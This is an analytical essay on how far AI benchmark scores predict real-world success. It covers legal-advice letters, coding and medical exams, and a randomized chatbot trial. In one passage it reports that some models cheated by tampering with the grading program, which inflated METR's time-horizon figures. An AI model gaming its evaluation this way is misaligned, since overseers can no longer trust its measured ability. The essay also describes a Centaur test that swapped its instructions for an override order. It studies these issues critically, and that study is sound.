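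*BrainBench* (2026) groups commonsense questions by the type of trap they contain. The results were what people would expect on questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 73%, and GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, got 0%. But on questions about negation and exceptions, GPT-4o Mini did best, with 73%, and GPT-5.4 with extended thinking did worst, with 47%. The percentages look like fractions of 15, so the gap may be only 11 right answers against 7, which could be luck. If it holds up on a larger test, it shows a weakness that people would not expect from the models' overall scores.

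The evidence for a gap between reciting and applying is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that the gap is larger in models than in people is weak. Some of the evidence also comes from looking only at failures. *CORE* (2025) reports that when GPT-4o failed a mathematics exercise through a conceptual error, it could usually state the relevant concept correctly afterwards. For example, it recited the rational root theorem after misusing it. This shows that ignorance of the definition wasn't the problem, but not how often a model that knows a definition misuses it, which someone relying on the model needs to know.

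Models' mistakes may still be regular even if they aren't like people's, which would help examiners. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. Their errors were concentrated in probability calculations and in areas where the science is still changing. If $\mathcal{F}_l$ is small and structured, someone who has watched many models fail could write keystone questions for models, just as examiners have done for people. The questions would need regular revision, since a retrained model may have new weaknesses. Shared mistakes would also make another company's model a poor source of second opinions.

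### What people infer from one right answer

Even regular mistakes cause trouble if the people using a model don't expect them. Few people write keystone questions before they start using a model. Most try a few things and form an impression. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to form this impression the human generalization function. Given a question $x'$ and the model's answer to it, the function gives the probability a person would then assign to the model answering another question $x$ correctly.

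They give an example in which a better model produces worse results. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Another answers every question about arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly, but fails at the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model would do at least as well as the first on any benchmark, because it gets everything right that the first does and more. But a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will reasonably assume that it can do single-variable calculus too, as a person could, and may then rely on its wrong answers.

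Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. The user gives the narrow model only the arithmetic, and it gets all 100 right. The user gives the better model all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, or two thirds. If each right answer is worth *b* and each wrong one costs nine times as much, the results are

$$\text{narrow model: } 100b \qquad\qquad \text{better model: } 200b - 100\times 9b = -700b$$

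The better model is more useful overall only if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good. A user who knew about the gap would not have given the model the single-variable questions, and would have gained 200*b*. The problem is therefore the mismatch between the model and the user's expectations. A score broken down by topic would have been enough to correct it, but a single average over all 300 questions would not.

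To find out how people generalize, the researchers ran an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, in subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates, so the researchers looked for pairs that would change people's minds. They estimated that people were more likely to revise after seeing a wrong answer (46%) than a right one (32%). For instance, after seeing a model fail at a basic question about colour, people expect it to do worse at chemistry, but seeing it succeed does little to raise their expectations.

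People's revisions followed enough of a pattern that BERT, a small language model from 2018, could predict from the text of the two questions whether someone would change an estimate. It scored 0.81 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 0.5 is chance. This made it possible to simulate what people would expect of a given model and compare that with what the model could do.

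The comparison uses a weighted score. If *y* is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *q* is the probability a person gives to its being right, then each question earns

$$yq + \alpha(1-y)(1-q)$$

The researchers average this and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α is the ratio of the harm from a wrong answer to the benefit from a right one. It corresponds to a reliance threshold of α/(1 + α), by the same rule as the charity's. These are the results for three of the eight models they tested.

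| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 has the highest score of the eight models at a threshold of 50% but the lowest at 99%, where Alpaca, a much smaller and weaker model, has the highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

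A difference of 0.013 is weak evidence for that conclusion. It is about an eighth of GPT-4's lead over Alpaca at 50%. The scores come from 500 pairs of questions. A simple percentage based on 500 answers would have a margin of error of about four points, although the comparison is somewhat more precise because every model got the same questions. GPT-4 was still ahead at 90%, already a demanding threshold.

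The *q* in these scores also comes from the fitted BERT model, not from people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca. The survey didn't name a model, so participants were judging language models in general. Because the 500 pairs were chosen at random, and such pairs rarely change anyone's mind, the scores probably reflect people's general expectations more than anything they learned from an answer. The scores also don't measure how often a cautious user would have gone wrong, since someone who requires 99% confidence won't use a model they give a 60% chance of being right.

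The same numbers seem to support another finding more firmly, which is that people had little idea where any of the models would fail, even the weak ones. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so a score of about 0.38 means that the simulated people gave it about a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. This was true of all eight models.

In some cases in the survey, a right answer misled people. After seeing Llama 2 correctly answer an economics question about consumer spending, participants became more confident that it could do a sum with brackets, but it couldn't. The model also kept track of three football players swapping positions in one puzzle, then lost track in another with almost the same wording. These examples are closer to the charity's concern than the averages are, because an adviser who has watched a model handle one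 letter about rent arrears will naturally trust it with the next.

### Easy questions and hard ones

People naturally expect a model to do better on easy questions than on hard ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this on 32 models from three families: OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA and the openly developed BLOOM. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers used a survey of human expectations to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100. Addition, for example, gets harder with more digits to carry. They worded each question in 15 different ways and sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, meaning the model refused, changed the subject or otherwise gave no answer.

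The expectation was right on average. In nearly every case, models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder. This is strong evidence that models' errors are related to human difficulty, and it gives the charity some reason to send a model the simple letters first.

Almost every model made errors even on the easiest questions. None of the LLaMA models reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and still made mistakes on easy ones. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. A person who can add two 50-digit numbers can also add 3,913 and 92, but in one reported case a model got this wrong when the prompt was "Add 3913 and 92" and right when it was written as a sum.

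An adviser who checks only the answers to hard questions will miss such errors. The charity's model, as supposed earlier, got 396 of 400 ordinary questions right and 79 of 100 unusual ones. If the advisers check only the unusual ones, they catch all 21 mistakes there but miss the four among the ordinary ones. An accuracy of 99% on the unchecked answers is more than enough if a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, but the charity only breaks even on them if it does 99 times as much. The advisers habitually assume that answers to ordinary questions contain no mistakes, which might be true of a conscientious human trainee's answers.

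Zhou and colleagues also found that making models larger and training them to follow instructions reduced the number of avoidant answers but replaced many of them with wrong ones. GPT-4 almost never declined to answer. Except in a few cases, models did not decline more often as the questions got harder. For the charity, a refusal is more useful than a guess that falls below its 90% threshold.

Volunteers who marked models' answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognized as hard. They reliably caught errors only on easy additions and on many of the anagrams, which take much less effort to check than to solve. Checking a draft letter about an eviction is not much easier than writing one.

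Most of the volunteers were not experts, and a housing adviser should do better with a letter than they did with graduate chemistry. The models are also old, and the researchers excluded those that use sophisticated reasoning or pass tasks to other software. A model that uses a calculator for its sums won't get 3,913 + 92 wrong. To find out whether there are kinds of easy work on which current models practically never fail, the charity would have to test them on a great many easy letters. If a model gets one easy letter in 200 wrong on average, it will make no mistakes in a test of 100 about 60% of the time.

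### A model trained to behave like people

If the problem is that models make different mistakes from people, one remedy might be to train a model on human behaviour, including the mistakes. Marcel Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained one of Meta's Llama models on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur could then predict the choices of people whose data it had never seen, and it also did well on some unfamiliar experiments.

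Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four experiments on which Centaur had done best and changed the text it was given. In one of them, participants decide which trees to plant in two gardens, pressing one key to accept a tree and another to reject it. Centaur normally reads the instructions and a record of the experiment so far, then predicts the participant's next choice. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time, whatever else the text said. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the order as "Please choose option A", which would test the same thing.) A model that followed the order would have predicted the participants' choices very badly, because they had read the real instructions.

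In all four experiments, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialized models psychologists had built for each one. It also beat those models when Liu and Ding deleted the instructions altogether, and in two of the four experiments it beat them even when only the list of earlier choices was left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues in the data, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices, and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

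The result is more limited than that conclusion suggests. Centaur did worse under every altered condition than with the original text, so the instructions made some difference. It was trained to predict people's choices, not to follow instructions, and a participant's previous choices are good evidence about the next one. Live Science quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who says that the wider programme "is not refuted" but that the burden of proof has shifted. Liu and Ding also did not examine the predictions about new participants and new experiments.

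Even so, Centaur illustrates the problem with keystones. Nobody who could follow the garden experiment would ignore a plain order to press J, so no psychologist would think to include one in a test. Thousands of ordinary trials would never have revealed that Centaur ignores it. Training on human choices had made Centaur's answers resemble people's without making it fail where people fail. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also tried Centaur on their own tasks and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

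### What would settle it

To decide between the two views, researchers would give the same exam to people and to current models, then give all those who passed the same practical tasks, with graders who didn't know which answers came from whom. In the classification tasks set by Mancoridis and colleagues, models that had defined a concept correctly were wrong 27.5% of the time. If people who had defined it correctly were wrong 25% of the time, the claim that a pass means less for a model would have little support, but if they were wrong only 5% of the time, it would be about as well supported as anything in this dispute. A few hundred answers from people would be enough to tell these results apart.

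Even if people and models had equal error rates, they might fail on different tasks. So the researchers should also show experienced users each successful candidate's exam answers and ask them to predict which tasks that candidate will get wrong. If users can do this as well for models as for people, they can use a model's exam result much as they would a person's. Models might also fail less often than people, but on tasks where nobody predicted failure. Defenders of scores would then be right about mistakes that do little harm, but their critics would have a strong case wherever one unexpected mistake would do great harm.

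The charity can run a small version itself. Before anyone sees the model's answers to the 500 test questions, the advisers pick the 100 they most expect it to get wrong. The model makes 25 mistakes. If the advisers had picked questions at random, they would catch about five of them. If they catch 20, checking the fifth of the letters where they most expect errors will remove most of the errors. If they catch six, their sense of what is difficult doesn't predict this model's mistakes, and they should either check every letter or accept an error rate of about 5%.

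## Whether scores predict success on tasks that were not tested

Advisers who can't tell by instinct which letters a model will get wrong may still be able to calculate it from test results. The best evidence for this is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which *Nature* published in April. Lexin Zhou also led the 2024 study of easy and hard questions. His new team mentions an exercise by Nicholas Carlini in which people predicted whether GPT-4 would get particular questions right and did only slightly better than chance. The team built a program to make such predictions.

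### Demands and abilities

The team began by writing 18 rubrics, each of which rates how much a question demands in one respect, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, with law under "applied sciences". The other two rate how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more skill. Ten easy sums, for example, leave more room for slips than one does, but they take no more skill at arithmetic. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, so a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

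Roughly, a question is at level 3 if a group would need 1,000 people to have a 95% chance that at least one of them could answer it, and at level 4 if it would need 10,000. In practice the ratings are judgements made against written descriptions, and they don't always fit this interpretation. In the preprint of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) suggest that a story like the one about Maxi's chocolate might be at level 4 for understanding other minds, although most seven-year-olds can follow it.

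GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of them, its ratings agreed closely with those that five people had settled on together (the average correlation was 0.86). The researchers then gave all the questions to 15 models. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for instance, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than that one and fitted a curve to the model's success rate at each level. In its simplest form the curve is

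$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s(a-d)}}$$

where *d* is the demand, *a* is the model's ability and *s* is how steeply success falls as the demand rises. When the demand equals the ability, the model succeeds half the time. The natural-science ability of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, came out at 4.3. It got 62% of the questions behind that estimate right. If the researchers had included every level-5 question 500 times, its accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. A score depends on the mix of questions, and an ability in this sense is meant not to.

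A model's profile is the set of its abilities. In the paper's example, a model with abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales is given a question with demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The model has enough of every ability except the second, where it has 2 and the question demands 4, so it will probably fail. With *s* = 1, the formula gives it a 12% chance of success. The profile shows that a model with more of the second ability would help, as would a version of the question that demands less of it. If the second scale is legal knowledge, the charity could paste the relevant statute into the prompt.

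With an ability of 4, the model would still fail half the time at level 4, so it would not be dependable there. To succeed 95% of the time with *s* = 1, a model needs an ability nearly three levels above the demand. With a steeper curve (*s* = 2), one and a half levels are enough.

### How good the predictions are

For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each language model instead of using this formula. Each predictor is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many simple decision trees. It takes the 19 numbers that describe a question and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. The researchers compared it with two predictors that work from the question's wording. One is a random forest that uses GloVe, an older method of turning words into lists of numbers. The other is a small Llama model that they trained to predict success.

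The table gives two measures for each predictor. Separation is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error, in brackets, is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. The figures come from the preprint and are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

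| Predictor | Tasks it had trained on | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.747 (0.037) |
| GloVe | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.480 (0.114) |
| Trained Llama | 0.840 (0.043) | 0.788 (0.075) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings separate right answers from wrong ones no better than the trained Llama does. They have an advantage when the questions come from a benchmark the predictor has never seen, where GloVe does no better than guessing. The model's overall score would do no better than guessing in any column, because it gives every question the same probability.

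A calibration error of 0.037 means that forecasts for new benchmarks are typically off by about four percentage points. If the charity had a forecast of 95% for some new kind of letter, the true rate could easily be 91%. At that rate, the model would still be worth using if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, but not if it does 19 times as much.

The predictions were worse for o1, which reasons before it answers and so most resembles current models. On new benchmarks, separation fell from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, but only from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on unfamiliar material mainly because the predictor's training questions don't cover enough combinations of demands. They also had too few questions hard enough to make strong models fail. More varied and harder questions would probably help, though researchers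 will have to keep finding hard ones as models improve. The new benchmarks also had only short questions with definite answers, so they didn't test tasks such as exchanging letters with a worried tenant.

Microsoft supported the research, and its summary, *ADeLe*, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the preprint, the separation for these models is 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and about 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. The 88% therefore appears to be the separation on familiar tasks, reported as accuracy. Even if it were the percentage of correct predictions, it would be less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would have been correct 71% of the time.

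Even with these reservations, the result strengthens the case for relying on scores. The predictor uses a model's record of right and wrong answers and no information about its internal workings. Rubrics that describe what people find demanding also predict models' failures fairly well, so those failures can't be completely unlike people's. But the result doesn't justify relying on a single average. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the tests demand different things.

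The predictions don't establish that the 18 scales measure what their names suggest (their construct validity). In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues report that a predictor does fairly well with only three numbers, none of which measures an ability: how unusual a question is, how long it takes, and how hard it is to guess. The method also can't anticipate the effect of small changes in wording, because two phrasings of the same question would normally get the same ratings and therefore the same forecast. One model got "Add 3913 and 92" wrong but got the same sum right when it was written in figures.

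### Predicting from leaderboards

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford (Kearns, 2025), used public leaderboard results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. This is partly because larger models do better at almost everything, but the average correlation was still 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of size.

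Kearns assumed that a model's size affects a few underlying capabilities, that these affect its scores, and that each score contains some error. He estimated the capabilities from 18 sets of puzzles and used them to predict results on the nineteenth, repeating this for each of the 19 sets. He fitted each prediction to the weaker 80% of models and checked it on the strongest 20%.

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
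|---|---|
| Kearns's capabilities | 1.156 |
| An earlier method of extracting capabilities | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

The errors are on a transformed scale, so they aren't percentage points. Kearns's method did better than the earlier one on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the difference comes from one set, about working out when somebody was free during a day. Without that set, the average errors are 0.89 and 0.99. The thesis better supports the value of other test results in general, since both methods made much smaller errors than predictions from size alone.

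*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) reports something similar for well-known benchmarks. A program called BenchPress used a model's scores on five of them to predict its scores on the rest, with a median error of 3.93 points. This can save money on testing. But both methods can predict a model's result on a test only if other models have already taken that test, and nobody has given thousands of models the charity's letters.

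### Rankings and success rates

Models' success rates can fall on new material while their order stays the same, as happened in the ImageNet retests. Suppose one model scores 95% on a law exam and another scores 90%, but on tenants' letters they score 85% and 80%. The model that did better on the exam is also better at the letters, but a charity that requires 90% and expected that model to match its exam score would be using a model that falls short.

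*Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI with exams for people, notes that studies since the ImageNet retests have found stable rankings under many other kinds of change. But it says this holds only for models trained on the same data and compared on related tasks, not for comparisons between models and people. A model that beat the human adviser on the exam can do worse than her at work if its score drops by ten points on real letters and hers doesn't drop.

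Language models don't share their training data, and their rankings are less stable. BenchPress correctly ordered 88% of pairs of models whose true scores were at least two points apart, and 92% of pairs at least five points apart. But benchmarks meant to measure the same skill can rank models very differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks in which models rate how serious a software vulnerability is. The two rankings of the same ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.29, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none beyond chance. Ignoring ties, the rankings agreed on the order of about 29 of the 45 pairs of models. One cause may be that the benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring answers.

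*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines another cause, "training on the test task". A developer trains a model on material that resembles a benchmark's questions but doesn't include the questions themselves. The researchers don't regard this as cheating, but it means that one family of models may look better than another only because it was trained on more of this material.

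Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried to remove this advantage by giving 61 models the same extra training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Before this training, even models from the same family ranked very differently on different benchmarks, but afterwards the rankings within families agreed almost perfectly. The table of scores also became almost "rank one", which means that one number for each model and one for each benchmark are nearly enough to reproduce it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to get a similar effect without a set of training questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, this method made the rankings agree much more closely.

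These experiments suggest that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from models' familiarity with particular kinds of question. But the experiments measure a model's potential, and the charity would be using the model without further training unless it has the staff and data to train it on old letters. If it can do that, the ranking by potential is the right one to use. If not, a model already well practised on similar work may be the better choice.

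### Good directions without a map

The cases so far involve new questions in familiar conditions. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues showed what can happen when the conditions change. They trained a model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, without giving it a map. It met the usual standard for success by giving legal turns and finding its way between places almost every time, including on journeys that weren't in its training data.

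The researchers then reconstructed the map implied by the model's directions. It included streets that don't exist, some of which crossed over other streets at impossible angles. Vafa has said that closing 1% of the streets cut the model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. A driver who knows the city can go around a closed road, but the model had learned how routes usually continue, which helps little after an unusual turn.

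In 2025 Vafa and others trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. With further training it could also estimate the forces on them, but the formula that best described its estimates was nothing like Newton's law of gravity and changed with each sample of solar systems. The model could predict orbits without having learned anything that carried over to forces.

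These two weaknesses are the critics' best evidence, because a larger test of the same kind would not have exposed them. The taxi model would have done just as well on another 10,000 ordinary journeys, as the hold-out principle correctly predicts, but that principle does not apply to journeys when roads are closed.

The researchers, however, found the taxi model's fault without looking inside it. They reconstructed its map from the directions it would accept, and they tested it with detours. They also proposed two checks on behaviour: the model should accept the same onward journeys after any two routes that lead to the same junction, and it should distinguish between routes that lead to different junctions. These checks work because the researchers knew what a map of a city requires. Equivalent checks for tenancy law are harder to write, but the charity could invent an amendment that doubles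 a notice period, include it in the prompt, and see whether the model changes every answer that depends on it.

The taxi and planet models were small and trained on one kind of data, so the results don't establish that a large language model has the same weakness. Variety in training also seems to help. Models that Vafa's team trained on random routes through the city formed a more accurate map than those trained on sensible routes, probably because random routes include more of the turns that a sensible driver avoids.

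### Code that passes its tests

A score can also fail to predict success on other tasks because the people who use the work judge it by a different standard. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to fix each problem by changing the project's code, and it succeeds if the new code passes a set of automated tests. The people who maintain these projects also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

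In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. This estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness with people's code, since they accepted only about two thirds of the human-written changes in the study, all of which the projects had adopted.

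If maintainers would reject half of the code that passes the tests, a model that scores 70% has solved only about 35% of the problems to their satisfaction. Some of the gap would be easy to close, because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments from the maintainer and try again. METR therefore didn't present the result as a basic limit on what the models can do.

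If the charity's solicitor marks only whether the legal advice is correct, the score does not measure whether a letter frightens the tenant or leaves out whom to ring. Knowing how the model works would not fix that. He would have to grade the whole letter, including its tone and practical details.

### When the score itself is wrong

All these predictions start from a score, and the score may not be accurate. One cause is contamination. If a model has memorized a share *k* of the questions and gets the rest right at a rate *p*, its score is

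$$k + (1-k)p$$

If a model scored 90% on a test but had memorized a fifth of the questions, it would get 87.5% of new ones right. If it had memorized three fifths, it would get 75%. But outsiders seldom know what fraction of the questions a model has memorized.

Faulty answer keys can distort a score in the other direction. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified and announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about a sixth of the whole benchmark, the tests rejected some correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name not given in the instructions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, since they could reproduce details of the original fixes.

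The two faults make high scores especially hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves all 500 problems correctly, but the tests reject its solutions to those 82. It would score about 84%. A weaker model could score higher by reproducing the original fixes from its training data. OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and audited that too in 2026.

Small faults matter when a decision is close. Suppose the charity's solicitor, tired after 400 letters, marked ten right answers as wrong. The model's score should then have been 485 instead of 475, or 97%, with an interval from about 95.5% to 98.5%. If the threshold were 95%, correcting the marks would turn an inconclusive result into a good case for using the model.

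The software around a model can also affect its score a great deal, as it did with Astra's two results on the ARC-AGI-3 games. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, found that changing only this software altered scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The uncertainty from having only 500 problems is at most about four points either way. A published margin of error usually covers only that uncertainty, so it can make a score look much more precise than it is.

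Scores are harder to interpret when a model cheats, for example by tampering with the program that grades it. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. METR doesn't consider these figures robust, partly because its tasks are too short to measure horizons above about 16 hours reliably.

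Someone who wants to rely on the model should use the lowest figure, because a program that passes its tests only by cheating isn't useful. Even that figure will be too high if some cheating goes undetected. For example, a charity that graded letters automatically by checking for the right statute and date could end up with a model that always includes both but gives bad advice in the rest of the letter.

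### Which changes a score survives

A sound score predicts how well a model will do on new questions from the same source. If the score is broken down by question type, the charity can also recalculate the average for a different mix of types. The work on demand ratings extends these predictions to unfamiliar types of question, as long as they combine demands that the tests have covered. The forecasts get less accurate as the questions get less familiar, but they remain useful.

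When the tasks change, models often keep the same ranking even though their success rates change, at least when the gap between two models is more than a few points and neither was trained specifically for the test. Published benchmark scores are therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist.

However many questions a test had, its score may not predict success after a change that requires something the test didn't, such as closed roads or, potentially, a new housing act. The score also doesn't predict success when the definition of success changes, as the maintainers' verdicts show. Having the eventual users do the grading is a straightforward remedy for the second problem, but the first requires the charity to anticipate the change.

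The charity can at least measure how accurately it predicts the model's success on new types of question. It could sort the 500 questions into ten types, such as repairs, deposits and evictions, and predict the success rate on each type from the results on the other nine. If the worst prediction is off by three percentage points, the charity has some reason to trust a forecast for an eleventh type. If the prediction for evictions is off by 20, the charity should test every new type separately before relying on the model for it.

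Whether predicting a model's success requires knowledge of its mechanism is unsettled, because nobody has compared predictions made with and without that knowledge on the same unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could give two teams the full test results for one model and let only the second team study its inner workings. Somebody else would then choose several hundred pieces of real work, including some with a changed rule or an unusual obstacle, and both teams would forecast the model's success on them. If the forecasts were equally good, defenders of test scores could fairly say that behaviour is enough. If the second team did better only on the changed tasks, critics would be right about those tasks, and users would know when a test score needs more support.

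## How the views are applied in medicine

Patients and doctors already use language models, so health services can't wait for that experiment to be done. Medicine also has evidence on most of the steps between a test score and a patient's care. Researchers have given models the licensing exam, tested them on altered versions of it, and studied patients and doctors using them. One American state has let a program handle prescription renewals.

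### Licensing exams

MedQA is a standard collection of multiple-choice questions like those American doctors answer to get a licence. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, reported scores of 60.2% for GPT-3.5 and 62.5% for Llama 2, where the pass mark is about 60%. Models now do far better. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, published in 2026, gives results for four models on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exams of 2019 and 2025. Grok-4 scored lowest, with 95.6% (about 35 mistakes), and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest, with 97.2% (about 22). The difference isn't statistically significant, so the exam can hardly rank these models any more. Gemini got more of the difficult questions wrong (6.8%) than the easy ones (1.6%), as one would expect a student to.

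Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that near-perfect scores on MedQA are accelerating calls to use language models in the clinic. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) write in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that the best models often outperform doctors on benchmarks, and that the main bottleneck is now putting models to use rather than the models themselves.

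In addition to exam results, American states expect a new doctor to have a medical degree and, normally, at least a year of supervised hospital work, during which senior doctors see how she deals with patients. A licensing score alone would therefore be weak grounds for letting a model practice unsupervised, even if it thought exactly as people do.

### An exam without the right answer

Bedi and colleagues wanted to know whether models reason through medical questions or recognize familiar patterns. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of those 68.

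| Model | Right on the original | Right on the altered version | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (92.6%) | 57 (83.8%) | 6 questions |
| o3-mini | 65 (95.6%) | 54 (79.4%) | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 (88.2%) | 42 (61.8%) | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 (92.6%) | 40 (58.8%) | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 58 (85.3%) | 33 (48.5%) | 25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 (80.9%) | 29 (42.6%) | 26 |

These figures come from the paper's table. The paper's text reports the falls differently, as 18 for GPT-4o, 23 for Claude and 25 for Gemini, so this evidence does not support ranking the three models.

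Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, because the medicine hasn't changed. But no doctors took the altered exam, and students also tend to find a question harder when "none of the above" is the answer. Licensing questions often ask for the best option offered, so when that option is removed, a candidate can reasonably wonder whether the examiner now wants the second best. The clinician's check should have removed the worst cases, but only one person did the checking. If doctors' scores had fallen by ten points, DeepSeek-R1's drop would look much like theirs, but Llama's would not. The claims about potemkins also lack a comparison with people.

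Even without that comparison, the result is a reason for caution about the original scores. A doctor's first few guesses are sometimes all wrong, and a model that picks the most plausible option listed won't help her then. A hospital that knew only of Llama's 81% would not have expected its score to drop to 43%. Scores fell least for the two models trained to reason before answering, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier, so a hospital considering a current model would need to repeat the test.

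Bedi and colleagues conclude that models should have only supporting roles, under human oversight, until they maintain their performance on unfamiliar cases. Although they write about reasoning, a model could meet their condition by its behaviour, so a defender of scores could accept it. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* takes a stricter position, closer to the critics'. It says that clinical use requires transparent reasoning as well as accuracy, because a model can reach the right diagnosis without considering the alternatives. A doctor can check a model's written reasoning against a clinical guideline, but that reasoning may not be how the model reached its answer, as with Claude's account of its addition.

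### Patients with a chatbot

An exam question includes everything relevant about the patient, but real patients don't provide all of that information. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, worked with Rebecca Payne and others on a randomized trial of what happens when members of the public consult a model. They released it as a preprint in 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

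The 1,298 participants, all in Britain, read medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do on a five-step scale, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one of GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the model users, which works out to a little under half of cases. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. Their users were right less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

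In the conversations, people often left out important symptoms, and the models often didn't ask for them. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but usually among other suggestions, and many participants then chose something else.

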